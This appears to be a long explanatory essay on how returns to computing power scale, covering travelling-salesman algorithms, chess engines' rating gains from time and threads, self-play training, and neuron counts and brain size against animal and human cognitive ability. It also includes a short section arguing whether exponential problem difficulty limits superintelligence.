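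The nearest-city rule then computes each gate's output. If an incoming wire is still unvisited when the tour enters a gate's cluster, that input was false. The wire is the nearest unvisited place, so the tour goes there and then to the outgoing wires, which makes the gate's output true. If the tour has already visited both incoming wires, both inputs were true. The exit is then nearest, so the tour leaves without visiting the outgoing wires, and the output is false. Kindervater and Lenstra arranged the final cluster so that the last city on the tour reveals the output of the whole circuit. A highly parallel method for finding that city could therefore evaluate any circuit, and circuit evaluation is the standard P-complete problem.

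As with other P-complete problems, a moderate number of processors still helps. With a million cities, the program compares about 500,000 candidates in an average step, or 5 × 10^11 in total. Processors can share the comparisons within a step and finish it in about 20 rounds, so the depth is about 20 million rounds and the speedup can reach 25,000. But a better program would divide the map into squares and look only at nearby cities. If that takes 50 comparisons per step, the program does one ten-thousandth of the work, and extra processors can make it at most about eight times as fast.

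The theorem concerns the particular tour that the nearest-city rule produces, on distances that Kindervater and Lenstra chose for the proof, and few people need that tour rather than another good one. They also describe a method that does run in parallel. It first builds the shortest network of roads that connects all the cities. Each city starts as its own group, and in each round every group adds the shortest road to any other group. The number of groups at least halves each round, so a million cities take at most 20 rounds. The salesman then follows a route around the network that uses each road twice, but skips cities he has already visited.

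A tour can be built by finding the shortest network that connects all the cities, walking each of its links twice, and skipping cities already visited. This tour is never more than twice as long as the shortest one, provided that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Removing one leg from the shortest tour leaves a network that connects all the cities, so the shortest network is no longer than the shortest tour. Walking each link twice therefore covers at most twice that tour's length, and skipping cities never lengthens the walk. So a tour within a factor of two of the shortest can be found in a highly parallel way, even though one popular way of building a tour is not.

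### How near is near enough

A factor of two is poor by modern standards. Good programs use local search, which starts from any complete tour and repeatedly tries small changes, such as removing two legs and reconnecting the pieces the other way, keeping those that shorten the tour. The best-known version, the Lin-Kernighan method, makes a chain of many such changes before deciding whether to keep them. Fast versions get within 1.5% of the shortest tour, according to computer scientist David Johnson's slides on the website of the statistics institute NISS.

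More computing narrows the gap further. In 1991, Johnson used repeated Lin-Kernighan runs to find a tour for a problem with 85,900 cities. According to the University of Waterloo's record table, the tour was 142,514,146 units long. The optimum was later found to be 142,382,641, so the 1991 tour was 0.09% too long. The best tour was 0.02% too long by 1998 and less than 0.01% too long by December 2001. Faster computers and better methods both contributed, and the table does not separate their effects.

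In a recent case, the same pattern unfolded over days rather than years. In December 2024, Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University in Denmark received a file of walking times between 81,998 bars in South Korea. One hour later he had a round trip of 15,399,990 seconds, or about 178 days, according to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*. The next day he combined 47 tours into one of 15,386,177 seconds, which was less than four hours shorter and was later proved to be the shortest possible.

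Running many separate searches is an easy way to use parallel hardware on this problem. Each processor starts from its own random tour and doesn't need to exchange anything with the others until the end. *The Traveling Salesman and Related Stochastic Problems* notes that the chance of finding the optimum rises with the number of starts. The improvement slows quickly, though. *Curse of scale-freeness* (2022) argues mathematically that the gap between the best result so far and the best attainable one shrinks as a power law in the number of independent starts, and tests this on travelling salesman problems. If the exponent were one quarter, halving the gap would take 16 times as many starts. Helsgaun did better by merging his 47 tours, since a merged tour can take its route through Seoul from one run and its route through Busan from another. Starting each search from the best tour so far also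 tends to work better than starting afresh, but then the searches must run one after another.

At the largest sizes, the gains become tiny. The World TSP asks for the shortest trip through about 1.9 million places on Earth. In October 2025, Yuichi Nagata shortened the best known tour, which is about 7.5 million kilometres long, by 44 metres, according to the University of Waterloo's *Solving TSPs*. The previous record, set in February 2021, was at most 0.0471% longer than the optimum, so the new tour could still be up to about 3,500 kilometres too long.

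### How the exact solver's running time grows

Concorde, the leading exact solver, combines branch and bound with much stronger lower bounds than programs of the 1980s used. Hoos and Stützle (2014), in *On the Empirical Scaling of Run-time for Finding Optimal Solutions*, measured how its running time grows with the number of cities. They generated 1,000 problems for each size from 500 to 1,500 cities, placing the cities at random in a square, and fitted three formulas to the median running time. They then tested the formulas on problems with up to 4,500 cities that they had not used for the fit.

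Concorde's developers had described the growth as exponential. At 4,500 cities, an exponential formula predicted a running time 30 times too long. A power law with an exponent of 3.78 predicted one about six times too short. The formula that worked lies between the two:

median seconds = 0.21 × 1.24194^√n

It was always within a factor of 1.6 of the measured median. Concorde took 57 minutes to solve a typical problem with 2,000 cities and four days to solve one with 4,500. At the largest size, Concorde solved only 65 of the 100 problems within the time allowed, but that is enough to determine the median.

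By this formula, each doubling of compute raises the square root of n by 3.2. A doubling adds about 300 cities for a user who can already solve 2,000, and about 440 for one who can solve 4,500. The number of solvable cities therefore grows as the square of the logarithm of compute, which is faster than logarithmic growth but slower than any power law.

The table compares the exact methods. The rows for the two simpler methods are based on a billion tours or steps per second and do not account for the enormous memory that Held and Karp's method needs. The Concorde row comes from the formula, and its last entry is extrapolated far beyond the sizes that Hoos and Stützle tested.

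| Exact method | Cities in one hour | Cities with a million times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring every tour | 16 | 21 |
| Held and Karp | 31 | 50 |
| Concorde | about 2,000 | about 11,800 |

Better methods added far more cities than a millionfold increase in compute did for either simpler method. The formula doesn't capture how much solving times vary between problems. Among random problems of the same size, the 90th-percentile time was about 20 times the 10th-percentile time. *Hard to Solve Instances of the Euclidean Traveling Salesman Problem* (2018) ran Concorde 100 times on each of 93 well-known test problems. Concorde solved every problem with fewer than 1,000 cities within a minute, but one run on a problem with 1,817 cities took almost 16 hours.

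### The largest tours with a proof

Finding the Korean bar tour took a day. Proving that no shorter one exists took about 44 years of processor time, spread over three months. Such a proof requires raising a lower bound on the length of any tour until it equals the length of the best tour found.

To compute a lower bound on the length of the shortest tour, Concorde gives each possible leg a value between 0 and 1, so that a tour may contain half a leg. The values of the legs at each city must add up to 2, and the values of the legs that leave any group of cities must add up to at least 2. Linear programming then finds the values that give the smallest total length, counting each leg in proportion to its value. Every real tour obeys these rules, so none can be shorter than this total. Concorde keeps adding rules that every real tour obeys but the current solution breaks, which raises the bound.

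When that stalls, the program branches. The University of Waterloo's *konbini40426 Computation* gives an example from a tour of 40,426 Japanese convenience stores. The legs crossing the edge of one group of stores added up to 2.8. A real tour must cross the edge of any group an even number of times, so the program split the problem into two cases, one with a total of at most 2 and the other with at least 4. This single step cut the gap between the lower bound and the best tour from 4,147 seconds to 1,526. Helsgaun had found that tour within 16 hours, and the proof that it was the shortest came about two months later.

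The University of Waterloo lists five large tours based on road maps, with very rough totals for the processor time on a single core.

| Tour | Year solved | Cities | Cases in the search | Total processor time | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US historic sites | 2016 | 49,603 | 830,505 | 231 years | 10 months |
| UK pubs | 2018 | 49,687 | 557,271 | 250 years | 18 months |
| Dutch monuments | 2021 | 57,912 | 386,025 | 97 years | 6 months |
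| Japanese stores | 2024 | 40,426 | 113,651 | 43 years | 2 months |
| Korean bars | 2025 | 81,998 | 2,121 | 44 years | 3 months |

The Korean tour is the largest road-map problem with a proof of optimality, according to the University of Waterloo. The largest problem of any kind solved to proven optimality is still an 85,900-city problem from chip design at Bell Laboratories. Concorde solved it in 2005 and 2006, according to the university's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*. That record has stood for about 20 years, while computers have become much faster.

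Parallel hardware was effective in all five cases. Without it, the proof for the Korean bars would have taken decades, and the servers at Waterloo did as much work as about 176 cores running continuously. But most of the progress since 2018 came from better use of each core. The Korean problem has 65% more cities than the UK pubs problem but took less than a fifth of the processor time. The team spent much longer on each subproblem, about 42 hours against 3, and tried 16 possible ways of splitting it before choosing one. The search therefore had far fewer subproblems, which also left fewer independent jobs to run in parallel. The team asks whether it was just lucky with this problem, as it lacks the computing time to test its methods on many others.

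Hoos and Stützle's formula gives about 6 × 10^18 years for the Korean tour. The formula describes Concorde running unaided on random cities, while the Waterloo team started from an optimal tour and adjusted the strategy as the search went on. Even so, an estimate more than 10^17 times too high shows that an exponential curve for one method is a poor guide to what people can do with another.

### Does exponential difficulty block superintelligence?

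One argument against rapid gains in machine intelligence relies on curves like Held and Karp's. Planning, designing chips and finding better AI methods all look like searches through enormous numbers of possibilities. If the work doubles with every small step in difficulty, an AI with a million times the computing power of its rivals would be only about twenty steps ahead. On this view, the growing amount of computation would limit even a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person), however many processors it had.

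The arithmetic is correct for finding exact answers by a fixed method, but that is a narrow case. A delivery firm doesn't care whether its route is 0.09% too long. NP-hardness concerns finding the exact optimum in the worst case, and useful thinking rarely requires an exact optimum or has to handle the worst case. Engineers build good aircraft without proving that no better aircraft exists. Intelligence can also be used to find better methods. Such methods raised the size of problem people could solve from 16 cities to 2,000, and nobody has shown that further improvement is impossible.

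Approximation does not work this well on every problem. Johnson's slides describe the travelling salesman problem as "not at all typical" of NP-hard problems, because exact and approximate methods work unusually well on it. Approximation also depends on the cities lying on something like a map. Hoos and Stützle point out that for arbitrary distances, no fast method can guarantee a good tour unless NP-hard problems have fast exact solutions. For some other tasks, a nearly correct answer is useless. A guess that gets 127 of the 128 bits of an encryption key right decrypts nothing, so an AI that had to try every key could handle keys only one bit longer with each doubling of compute. Safe encryption depends on this, and it would hold against a very intelligent machine as long as the machine found no shortcut.

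The argument is also weaker than it seems, because exponential growth in the required computation limits people too. That growth would explain why no mind finds the perfect plan, but it doesn't imply that ability stops improving near the human level. A person does not find the shortest route through 50 cities by thought alone, while a laptop running the Concorde solver usually does in moments.

Rapid progress would be possible even if each improvement to an AI were exponentially harder to find than the last. Suppose each improvement takes twice as much work as the one before and makes the AI m times as fast at finding the next. The time per improvement then changes by a factor of 2/m at every step. If m is 1.5, each step takes a third longer than the last, and the tenth step after the first takes about 18 times as long as the first. If m is 3, each step takes two thirds as long as the last,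 and all the steps together, however many there are, take less than three times as long as the first. Whether the growing difficulty prevents rapid progress therefore depends on m, and complexity theory does not provide an estimate of it.

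## Chess engines given more time or more processors

A chess engine, or chess-playing program, also faces possibilities that multiply with each move it looks ahead. It has only seconds or minutes per move, so it examines some possibilities and estimates the rest. Extra compute lets it look further ahead before estimating. Chess programs have played people and one another since the 1950s, leaving a long record of results, and anyone with a good computer can run controlled experiments on current engines.

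### How an engine looks ahead

The engine lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those replies, and so on, forming a tree of possible lines of play. At the end of each line it scores the position, for example by counting the pieces on each side. It then works backwards, assuming the opponent always picks the reply that is worst for the engine, and plays the move with the highest guaranteed score.

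A position in the middle of a chess game typically offers about 30 moves, so looking ahead each further half-move (a move by one side) multiplies the number of lines by 30. Looking ten half-moves ahead means about 6 × 10^14 lines. Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second and would have needed 34 days to examine that many.

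Engines avoid most of this work by pruning. Suppose the engine has found that a knight move leaves it no worse than equal. If it then sees that one reply to a bishop move wins its queen, it can drop the bishop move without checking the other replies, because that reply already makes it worse than the knight move. This shortcut never changes the engine's choice. In the best case, where the engine always examines the strongest move first, searching ten half-moves requires about 2 × 30^5 lines, or 49 million, which Deep Blue could examine in a quarter of a second. Each extra half-move then multiplies the work by about 5.5 instead of 30, so the engine can look twice as far ahead with the same compute.

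Modern engines also cut short any line that looks unpromising, at the risk of missing something. Stockfish, a free engine that has won most of the recent computer championships, relies on this heavily. In its developers' measurements from the starting position, version 17 examined 357 million positions to reach a nominal depth of 49 half-moves, so each extra half-move multiplied the number of positions by about 1.5 on average. Version 10 needed 338 times as many positions to reach the same nominal depth. Both versions follow most lines much less far than that. At version 17's rate, each doubling of compute adds about 1.7 half-moves, however far ahead the engine already looks. Look-ahead therefore grows with the logarithm of compute, and playing strength does too if each extra half-move adds about the same amount of strength.

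### What an Elo rating measures

The physicist Arpad Elo designed his rating system for human tournament players. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0, and the ratings predict the average score:

A's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64%, one rated 200 points above 76%, and one rated 400 points above 91%. The odds, meaning the player's expected score divided by the opponent's, are 10^(rating gap/400).

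Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, explain why a logarithmic return to compute in Elo is equivalent to a power-law return in the odds against a fixed opponent. Each player can be given a playing strength such that the odds between two players equal the ratio of their strengths. The Elo rating is then 400 times the base-10 logarithm of that strength. If a rating rises by c points with every tenfold increase in compute, strength grows as compute to the power c/400.

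Elo ratings form an interval scale, since adding the same number of points to everyone changes no prediction. They also assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Jones (2021) points out in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* that this would make the system useless for rock-paper-scissors.

### Sixty years of chess programs

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compiles a history of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. It fits a straight line to the Elo ratings of 31 programs against the logarithm of computing power, measured in positions examined per second. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points, and computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. Deep Blue's team had used a similar figure, 200 points per tenfold increase in speed, to plan the hardware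 it needed to beat Kasparov.

A tenfold increase in compute adds 242 Elo points, which multiplies the odds by 10^(242/400), or about 4. The odds therefore grow as about the 0.6 power of compute. Each doubling adds 73 points, so an engine with twice the compute should score about 60% against the same engine without the increase. To reach odds of ten to one, it would need about 45 times the compute.

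Thompson and colleagues found nearly the same slope for 104 programs that play the board game Go (246 points per tenfold increase), but computing power accounted for only 49% of the variation. Part of the reason may be that a new search method, Monte Carlo tree search, sharply improved Go programs after 2006 by concentrating the search on promising moves.

The paper found logarithmic returns outside games too. At the US weather agency, the error in three-day temperature forecasts fell by a third of a degree Fahrenheit with each tenfold increase in computing power. Predictions of protein shapes improved by 6.7 points on a 100-point scale per tenfold increase, but that estimate rests on five systems, because almost none of the roughly 200 papers checked reported their computing power. Neither trend can continue forever. The three-day error was 3.0 degrees in 2017, so at this rate nine more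 tenfold increases would bring it to zero.

Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law to the Elo rating itself and got an exponent of 0.05. They contrasted such small exponents with the 0.25 to 0.4 that economists estimate for the effect of physical capital on national income. The comparison means little for chess because the Elo scale has no true zero.

The historical slope may also include gains from better software, because programmers improved chess programs over the same decades in which hardware got faster, and the 88% can't separate the two effects. Computing power in the chess record grew by 38% a year, or tenfold in about seven years. If better software had added 15 points a year, it would have contributed about 107 of the 242 points, and the line would have fitted just as well. Thompson and colleagues argue that computing power causes better performance, because engineers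 test this before they buy hardware, and because owners would not otherwise have spent hundreds of millions of dollars. That is a good argument that computing power helps, but it does not show how much of the 242 points came from it. Their paper also cites an experiment suggesting that a modern engine on a 100 MHz desktop computer from 1994 would have played at Kasparov's level, years before Deep Blue did so with far more computing power.

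### Eight processors or eight times the time

Stockfish's developers tested the effect of computing power by keeping the software fixed and changing only the compute, in games of 60 seconds a side plus 0.6 seconds per move. Running on eight threads, the engine played 1,000 games against itself on one thread, winning 476, drawing 521 and losing 3, a gain of 179 Elo points. One thread given eight times as long, which is equivalent to a processor eight times as fast, gained 218 points over one thread with the normal time.

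Three doublings of thinking time added 218 rating points, or 73 points each, which matches the historical slope. Eight threads added 179 points, equivalent to 2.46 doublings, so they acted like a single processor about 5.5 times as fast. The developers report 82% efficiency, which is the ratio of the two rating gains. Measured by speed, the efficiency is 5.5 out of 8, or 69%. Even that is slightly too high, because the first doubling usually adds more points than the third.

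In faster games of 10 seconds a side plus 0.1 seconds per move, eight threads were 327 points stronger than one thread and 66 points weaker than one thread with eight times the time. Together, these figures imply that eight times the time was worth about 393 points, or 131 per doubling, and that eight threads were equivalent to about 5.6 times the speed. Each doubling was worth far more than in the slower games, but parallel hardware replaced serial speed about equally well. The value of a doubling depends on how much compute the engine already has, so the match between the slower games and the historical slope is partly coincidence.

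A pseudonymous tester on a chess programming forum, fastgm, tested whether extra threads could make up for less time in *Stockfish 8*. Against one thread with the full time, two threads with half the time scored 49.0%, and four threads with a quarter of the time scored 47.4%. Another forum member calculated that two threads were worth 1.91 times the speed of one, and four threads 3.52 times. Someone else noticed that Amdahl's law reproduces both figures if 4.5% of the work cannot be split among threads. By that formula, 64 threads would be worth about 17 times the speed, and no number of threads would be worth more than about 22 times.

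Stockfish's developers later tested 64 threads and got a much better result. The 64 threads had to examine about twice as many positions in total to match one thread, so they were worth about one thread running 32 times as fast. The test counted positions rather than seconds, so it left out any slowdown from memory or heat. It also used a later version of the engine, which may explain some of the difference. But the developers found that the share of wasted work shrinks as the engine gets more positions to examine per game, so the 4.5% is not a fixed property of the program. Parallel chess search therefore behaves more like Gustafson's growing simulations than like Amdahl's fixed task. From this trend, the developers predict at least 80% efficiency for more than 300 threads at championship time limits, but those games involve over a thousand times as many positions as any they tested.

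### Why parallel search wastes work

If an engine examined every line, its work would be easy to split among threads because no line would depend on another's result, but pruning creates that dependence. Once the engine has the result for the knight move, it can drop the bishop move after a single reply. A second thread that starts on the bishop move before that result is ready may examine thousands of positions that a single thread would have skipped. Pruning is still worthwhile because it saves far more work than the threads waste. In the example with ten half-moves, it cut the number of lines by a factor of 12 million.

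Stockfish's threads coordinate loosely. They all search the same position and record what they find in a shared table that the others can read. Some of them inevitably duplicate each other's work.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) measured the same kind of loss in a very different engine. In this engine, a neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and Monte Carlo tree search uses those estimates to decide which line to extend next. Each new estimate can change that decision. When 16 searches run at once, each chooses its line before the other 15 results are available.

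With 1,000 searches per move, running 16 at a time made the matches about eleven times as fast and lowered the rating by an estimated 45 points. The estimate is uncertain because each match had only 100 games. With 100 searches per move, the loss was about 235 points. When 16 searches run at a time, the engine can react to new information only about six times in 100 searches, compared with about 60 times in 1,000. Parallel hardware replaces serial speed better when each unit has more work to do, as Brent's theorem would suggest.

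### Draws hide some of the gains

*Elo gain by core doubling* (fastgm, 2020) ran Stockfish 11 on a 64-core processor and matched each number of threads against half as many, with 3,000 games per match. The last column shows how many games the side with more threads won for each one it lost.

| Threads | Elo gain | Draws | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 1 | 91 | 59% | 4.3 |
| 4 against 2 | 81 | 63% | 4.1 |
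| 8 against 4 | 66 | 68% | 3.8 |
| 16 against 8 | 49 | 72% | 3.1 |
| 32 against 16 | 46 | 74% | 3.0 |
| 64 against 32 | 47 | 76% | 3.5 |
| 128 against 64 | 14 | 80% | 1.5 |

The last row doubles the number of threads without doubling the hardware. The chip has 64 cores, so 128 threads share them in pairs and examine only about 40% more positions than 64 threads do.

Up to 64 threads, the gain per doubling fell by about half, from 91 Elo points to 47. Wins per loss fell much less, from 4.3 to 3.5. Most of the decline in Elo gain came from draws, which move both sides' scores towards 50% and become more common as both sides make fewer serious mistakes. Engines with more threads still found better moves, but fewer of their opponents' errors were large enough to turn those moves into wins. If two perfect players would always draw, as most experts believe, Elo gains must eventually shrink to zero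 as compute grows.

The choice of openings changes the result in the same way. Stockfish's developers played version 17 against version 14 on the same hardware, at 60 seconds a side. Version 17 was 164 points stronger when games started from lopsided positions chosen to avoid draws, and 72 points stronger when they started from balanced ones. The games came in pairs, with each program playing both sides of the same opening. Even from balanced positions, version 17 came out ahead in 13,475 pairs and behind in 131.

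### Software measured in hardware

Measuring how much extra time the older program needs to draw level avoids the scale altogether. In 10-second games, Stockfish 14 needed about six times as long as Stockfish 17. Similarly, according to the Stockfish 17 release notes, users upgrading from version 14 can analyse games at least six times as fast at roughly the same quality. The developers put the factor at 16 in 60-second games, but this is an extrapolation, because version 14 never had more than eight times as long in their published results and was still behind.

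Version 14 came out in mid-2021 and version 17 in September 2024, so a factor of 6 to 16 equals doubling hardware speed every 10 to 15 months. Processor clock speeds now take decades to double. Like extra threads, the better software helped more in longer games, at least when measured by how many times more thinking time version 14 needed to match it.

Much of the progress came from judging positions better. Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, was the first official version to score positions with a small neural network, and it was roughly 130 points stronger than version 11, according to *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026). Stockfish 18 was up to 46 points stronger than version 17, and Stockfish 19 was up to 44 points stronger than version 18.

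Evaluating each position more accurately also takes computing power that could be used to search more positions. Stockfish's network saves time by updating its previous calculation after each move instead of starting again. When the developers switched this shortcut off, the engine examined 46% fewer positions per second and lost 68 points in 60-second games. That is about 76 points per doubling of speed, close to the 73 from the time test.

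### Programs that teach themselves

Neural-network players give clearer evidence about training compute, because one person can train hundreds of them in the same way. Most follow AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its network starts by choosing random moves, a tree search improves on those choices, and the network then learns to predict the improved choices. Developers can use compute for training or for the search during a game.

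Jones trained about 200 such networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Jones played the networks against one another in 700 million games. At first, extra training compute made no difference, and the networks played no better than at random. Then ratings rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in compute, until the networks reached perfect play. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

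On the rising part of the curve, a network with twice the compute won about two thirds of its games. Jones notes that a player with twice the compute would also win exactly two thirds of the time in a game of pure chance, where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. He says the match may be a coincidence. The fitted slope of 500 points implies an exponent of 1.25 and a win rate of 70%, slightly higher than in the random game.

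Jones also compared adding compute in training with adding it during play. A network trained with ten times as much compute needed only about one fifteenth of the search during play to be equally strong. This surprised him, because he had expected a given gain in strength to take much less compute during play than in training. His explanation is that search during a game has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to improve play across all positions.

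Neumann and Gros found an exponent of 0.55 for training compute in the board games Connect Four and Pentago, or 220 rating points per tenfold increase. The results for the two games were almost identical. They trained each setup six times from different random starting points. They don't know why Hex has a steeper slope. In Connect Four, ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of compute until the networks nearly matched a perfect player.

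More search during play brings diminishing returns in chess. Braun's network, which he trained for two and a half days on eight consumer graphics cards, had a rating of about 1,660 when it played its first choice without search. It reached about 2,460 with 100 searches per move, 2,930 with 1,000, 3,110 with 10,000 and 3,250 with 100,000. The three tenfold increases added about 470, 190 and 140 points. Running several searches at once at the two largest settings probably lowered those ratings by a few points, but not enough to explain the shrinking gains.

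More compute can also make a program worse. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports that in checkers and Oware, a game of moving seeds between pits, larger networks played better up to a point and then worse. Oware networks trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so perfect play was not the limit. In these games, many lines of play lead to the same few endings, so those endings appear often in the training data. The largest networks became better at judging them but worse at judging opening positions, which matter more for winning.

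## Neuron counts and cognitive ability in animals and people

Researchers have to compare brains that already differ in size, and those brains differ in many other ways too. A programmer, by contrast, can double a chess engine's processors and leave everything else unchanged. The evidence from brains is therefore weaker than the evidence from chess, although it covers a much wider range of abilities.

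### Counting neurons

Brain mass varies by a factor of about 100,000 across mammals, and elephants and many whales have heavier brains than people. Researchers long used mass to estimate the number of neurons, because counting the neurons in a whole brain was laborious. In 2005, the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a quick method in which researchers turn brain tissue into a uniform liquid, count the cell nuclei in small samples, and scale up to the whole.

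Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, reports that brain mass scales with neuron count by a different power law in different groups of mammals. In rodents, mass grows as the number of neurons to the power 1.55, so a brain with ten times the neurons is 35 times as heavy. In primates the exponent is 1.06, so a brain with ten times the neurons is only 11 times as heavy. Rodent species with more neurons also have larger neurons on average, while average neuron size stays about the same across primates. A primate brain with twice the mass of another therefore has about 93% more neurons, compared with 56% more for rodents.

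This explains how the capuchin monkey can behave much more flexibly than the capybara, a giant rodent with a heavier brain but fewer than half as many neurons. The human brain has 86 billion neurons, close to the 93 billion that the primate rule predicts for its mass. A rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms.

| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
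|---|---|---|---|
| Capybara | 75 g | 1.6 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Capuchin monkey | 52 g | 3.7 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Human | 1,508 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

The elephant figures come from one adult male. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues counted the neurons in half of its brain and doubled the totals (*The elephant brain in numbers*, 2014). The elephant had three times as many neurons as a person, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Other mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, while this elephant had 45. They suggest that the extra neurons control the trunk, which has no bones or joints to restrict it.

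Before this count, the group had proposed that cognitive ability rises with the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum. Elephants have about three times as many of these neurons as people. The group now proposes that ability rises with the number in the cortex alone, where people have about three times as many as elephants. This fits other species fairly well. Gorillas and orangutans have roughly 9 billion neurons in the cortex, chimpanzees 8 billion, and macaques and baboons 1 to 3 billion, which would place the elephant between the monkeys and the apes. But the group changed its hypothesis to fit the elephant, so the elephant is not strong evidence for the new version.

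Birds provide a more independent test. Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, counted neurons in 28 species and found that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many as primates with brains of the same mass. Lewis (2016), in *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons*, reports that the parrots had between 227 million and 3.14 billion neurons in the part of the forebrain that does the job of the cortex, and that the songbirds, a group that includes crows and ravens, had between 136 million and 2.17 billion. The parrots with the most have about as many of these neurons as baboons, whose brains are far heavier.

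Neuron counts do not fully explain birds' cognitive ability, however. Olkowicz and colleagues write that crows, their relatives and some parrots can match great apes on some cognitive feats, yet these birds have fewer than half as many neurons in the relevant region as a chimpanzee. Either the feats require fewer neurons than a chimpanzee has, or each bird neuron does more than a chimpanzee neuron.

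### Overall size or size relative to the body

An older measure, the encephalization quotient (EQ), is the ratio of an animal's brain mass to the mass expected for its body size. It became popular because people have an EQ of 7 to 8, the highest of any mammal. EQ predicts cognitive ability less well in other species. Capuchin monkeys have a much higher EQ than gorillas, but gorillas do better on cognitive tests.

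A 2007 meta-analysis by Robert Deaner and colleagues, which pooled the results of many earlier studies, found that absolute brain size predicted the cognitive ability of non-human primates better than EQ did. In *Bigger is smarter* (2007), a news release from Grand Valley State University, Deaner said that correcting completely for body size was almost certainly a mistake, but that some correction was probably needed and the study had too few species to settle the matter.

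MacLean and colleagues later tested 36 species on two tasks that require self-control. In one, the experimenter hides food under the same cup several times and then moves it to another cup in full view, and the animal has to resist searching the first cup again. In the other, food lies inside a transparent tube, and the animal has to go round to the open end instead of reaching straight for the food. Absolute brain volume predicted the scores best, and relative volume did worse.

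That result depends heavily on monkeys and apes. *Self-control has a social role in primates* points out that the relation with brain size was significant among them (p < 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce so strong a relation less than once in a hundred times) but not among the other mammals (p = 0.71). Monkeys and apes were also the only animals to score better than chance on the cup task. Most of the other groups had far fewer species, and only three birds did the cup task, so a weak relation in those groups could easily have gone undetected.

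Relative brain size is the better predictor in some studies. *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals*, a review that calls the whole hypothesis highly controversial, cites a comparison of 39 carnivore species in which relative brain size predicted success at solving a problem. Absolute and relative brain size are hard to separate statistically. Body size accounts for more than 90% of the variation in brain size among primates, according to *Whatever you want*, a paper on inconsistent results in this field. Species with large brains nearly always have large bodies too, so a few dozen species provide little independent variation to show which measure matters.

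*A farewell to EQ* proposes a better correction for body size. In some primates, males are much larger than females and have somewhat larger brains, but presumably not better minds, so the extra brain tissue should be roughly what a larger body needs. On this basis, the brain mass needed to run a body grows as body mass to the power 0.27, so a body ten times as heavy needs a brain about 1.9 times as heavy. The traditional exponent of about two thirds would require a brain 4.6 times as heavy, which is why gorillas score so low on EQ. The new measure fits the results of cognitive experiments better than EQ and preserves most of a large animal's advantage.

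### Brain volume and test scores in people

The first study to compare intelligence with brain volume measured by a scanner, in 1991, found a correlation of 0.51 in 40 college students, according to *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2018). A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. The estimate has fallen as samples have grown. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* reports that a meta-analysis of 24 scanning studies found a correlation of 0.33, and a later one of 88 studies found 0.24. Publication bias may explain part of the decline, since researchers publish strong correlations more often than weak ones.

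Nave and colleagues tried to avoid that bias by registering their analysis plan in advance. *Inferring neurocognition using artificial intelligence on brain MRIs* reports that they found a correlation of 0.19 in 13,608 adults. The participants came from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Its "fluid intelligence" score is the number of correct answers to 13 questions in two minutes, according to *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence*. A short test like this gives a noisy score, and noise in either measurement weakens a correlation.

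Better intelligence tests give higher correlations with brain volume. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* combined four tests into one measure of general ability, which had a correlation of 0.276 with brain volume in 18,426 people, according to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*. That review also cites a re-analysis of older studies that found correlations of 0.31 among healthy adults and 0.39 where the intelligence tests were good. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) pooled 86 studies with more than 26,000 people and analysed them in many ways. Most reasonable analyses gave correlations in the mid-0.20s.

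A correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. A person whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average can expect to score about 3.6 IQ points above average. Of two people picked at random, the one with the larger brain will have the higher score about 58% of the time.

Even this modest relation may not show the effect of brain size alone. Men's brains are about a tenth larger than women's on average, but their mean test scores differ very little or not at all. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* suggests that other features of brain structure and connectivity compensate for the difference in size. In preliminary counts by Herculano-Houzel's group, rats with larger brains did not have more neurons than other rats of the same age. If the same is true of people, the human studies provide little evidence about neuron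 counts.

### Why size matters more between species than between people

The correlation between brain size and cognitive ability depends on how much brain size varies in the group studied. Among adults, brain volume has a standard deviation of about 10%. A human brain has three times the mass of a gorilla's, a difference equal to more than eleven successive 10% increases. Brain size varies so little among people that it can account for only a small part of their differences in ability, even if it matters a great deal across a threefold range.

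Comparing species means comparing averages, in which other influences also tend to cancel out. In a population where scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume contributes a standard deviation of 3.6 points, and everything else, such as health, schooling and the exact wiring of the brain, contributes 14.6. (The two add as squares, so they need not total 15.) For the average of 10,000 people, the part from everything else shrinks to 0.15 points, because influences that raise some people's scores offset those that lower others'.

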